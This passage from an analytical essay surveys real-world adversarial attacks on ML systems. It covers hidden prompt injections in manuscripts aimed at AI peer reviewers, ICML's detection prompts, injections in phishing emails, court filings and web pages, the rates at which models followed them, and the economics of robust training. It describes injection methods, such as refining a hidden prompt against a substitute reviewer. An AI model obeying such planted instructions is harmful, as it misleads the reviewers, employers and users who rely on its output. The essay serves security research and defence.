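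In academic publishing, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 manuscripts on a public preprint site that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Some demanded a positive review, while others set out a detailed scheme for evaluating the paper. Smithsonian Magazine reports that one co-author defended the practice to *Nikkei Asia* as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, but the requests for praise make that defence less convincing. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, compare such prompts to offering a bribe to someone who is forbidden to accept one. They treat the prompts as misconduct even though ICML's reviewers weren't allowed to use language models.

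Laboratory tests have produced conflicting results on whether these prompts work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added one of the real prompts to papers and had GPT-4o review them, repeating the test five times. The reviews still included negative points, which the prompt had asked the model to leave out. The ratings were very high with or without the prompt, so the test couldn't show any benefit. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that a fixed hidden prompt did raise AI reviewers' scores. It also describes a stronger attack, which refines the prompt by testing it repeatedly on a substitute reviewer.

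The best evidence from real use comes from the organisers of ICML 2026, who put their own hidden prompts into all submitted papers to catch reviewers who broke the rules on AI. According to The Transmitter, they identified hundreds of such reviewers, and the conference rejected just under 500 papers for violating its policy. Hidden text in a submitted paper can therefore reach a reviewer's language model and change what it writes. Getting the model to leave a telltale sign is presumably easier than getting it to recommend a bad paper, so these results don't show whether the authors' prompts worked.

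Attempts also occur outside these three settings. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) describes a litigant who hid instructions to AI in legal filings and hid more after being caught. Whether either attempt counts as evasion depends on the AI's task. Labeling a phishing message safe is a misclassification, but an email assistant that writes a misleading summary may not have classified anything.

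### How common hidden instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 hidden or planted instructions for AI systems on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most cases. Some instructions targeted hiring systems or tried to manipulate reputations, while others only told AI systems to leave the site's content alone. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of cases, and the rates were highest for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

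An attack that rarely works can still be useful to someone who can publish the same text on thousands of pages, but it is unlikely to help an applicant who wants one particular job.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search through an archive of public web pages. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used a language model to judge the intent behind them, and checked the findings by hand. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. The researchers saw few signs of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. They expect attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, partly because AI agents reduce the attacker's costs. That would lower the $700 cost in the phishing example above.

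The archive excludes most social media, and neither search covered emails, résumés or papers under review. The one-in-100,000 figure therefore doesn't apply to those channels, where the sender often wants to influence a specific decision.

### Does a crude input count?

The answer to premise 5 depends a great deal on which attacks count:

| Case | Who did it | Calculated or tailored to the target? | Did it work? |
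|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Criminals | No sign of it | Partly, since the detector was unsure |
| Tax office fraud | Criminals | No sign of it | Yes |
| Cylance malware detector | Researchers | Yes, from the product itself | Yes |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers | Yes, on a substitute model | Yes, against one part of the filter |
| Hidden text in manuscripts | Authors | No sign of it | Unknown |
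| Hidden text in résumés | Applicants | No sign of it | Unknown |
| Scam advertisement | Scammers | No sign of it | Unconfirmed |

If only calculated changes count, the table contains no confirmed attack by a criminal. ("No sign of it" is weak evidence, because a scammer could have tested drafts on a chatbot without leaving a trace.)

The definition of an evasion attack doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change, so misspelling a word in a spam message counts as one. Nasr and colleagues accept that a real attacker might try random changes to a file and keep the best ones, without computing gradients. It would be strange to count the same altered file as evasion only if its author had computed gradients. On this reading, the tax office fraud counts, and so do the old tricks found among the phishing pages.

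Not every malicious input that a model misses should count as an evasion attack, though. Most of the 9,000 phishing pages were unlike the training data. Their makers may never have thought about the detector, which can miss a page that imitates an unfamiliar bank even if nobody altered the page to evade it. If those pages counted, a single company would see thousands of evasion attacks a month, but the term would barely distinguish attacks from ordinary model errors.

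A sensible count includes every deliberate change, crude or not. That count is well above zero, but the exact number is unknown because Apruzzese and colleagues checked only a small subset of the pages for tricks. A narrower count, limited to tiny calculated changes, is more useful for deciding whether to train a model against them, since that training may do nothing about a missing logo. Operators who want to know whether an open channel will attract abuse are better served by the broader count.

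### Why there are so few documented cases

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues still found "relatively few documented operational incidents" in AI security, despite a large academic literature. They write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers to attacks optimised against a model, but they support this by citing Apruzzese and colleagues and the survey of 271 practitioners. When elShehaby and Matrawy say that no concrete evidence exists of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, they also rely on Apruzzese and colleagues. The view remains common, but these recent statements add little new evidence for it.

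The count may be low because attackers have few openings and better options. Raff and colleagues give the example of malware authors, who can get past antivirus software with "packers", cheap and widely available tools that disguise a file's contents. Someone able to alter a hospital's medical scans could more easily edit the patient's record. In the survey of 139 practitioners, the most common reasons for considering evasion irrelevant were that attackers couldn't reach the necessary data (11 answers), that the threat didn't fit the application (10), and that nobody would have enough motive (7). Some respondents had confused live inputs with training data, which may weaken the first reason.

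If roughly half of systems accept inputs from outsiders, a lack of access can't fully explain why adversarial attacks are rare. The better options attackers have probably explain more, but those options may not last. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way into companies that improve only their ordinary security.

The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody records them. When an evasion attack succeeds, the system logs a normal decision, such as an email marked "legitimate". Someone has to discover the error, suspect an attack and report it publicly. If each step happens one time in ten, a thousand successful attacks produce one public report on average.

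Databases of AI incidents probably miss many small evasions. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with figures updated to July 2026. The largest has over 16,600 entries. ATLAS had 31 case studies. Most of the collections mix AI security with other problems, such as unethical uses of AI, and most rely on published sources such as media articles instead of reports from the organisations affected. A journalist is likely to hear about a $77 million fraud, but not about a spam campaign that got through for a week. The paper's proposed definition of a security incident also requires harm of a listed kind, so many small evasions wouldn't qualify even if someone reported them.

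Mandatory reporting will help only a little. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues say it applies from 2 August 2026, before the postponed high-risk requirements. Like Article 15, Article 73 doesn't cover ordinary spam filters and malware scanners.

The two explanations can be tested by looking for attacks directly instead of waiting for reports. If underreporting were the main reason, such searches should find many more attacks than the databases contain, including calculated ones. The phishing study and the web searches both found many attempts, but nearly all were crude. Poor reporting therefore probably explains much of why the databases contain so few evasion attacks, while easier alternatives explain why the known ones are so simple. The second conclusion is less certain because a calculated attack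 that worked perfectly would be the hardest to find.

### How many attacks would justify a defence

Raff and colleagues offer a way to judge how much the uncertainty matters. Let A be a model's accuracy, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the robust model is worth having when

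A × p > z.

Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Gmail's file identifier from 99% to 97%, so z was 0.02. By this rule, the training would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If an error on an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

An operator can estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks, without waiting for incident reports. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 1,500 inputs and find no attacks, the operator can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.2%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one attack in at least 95% of such samples. This works for spam, where attacks are numerous and each does little damage, but it would almost certainly miss an attacker who sends one altered file to one valuable target.
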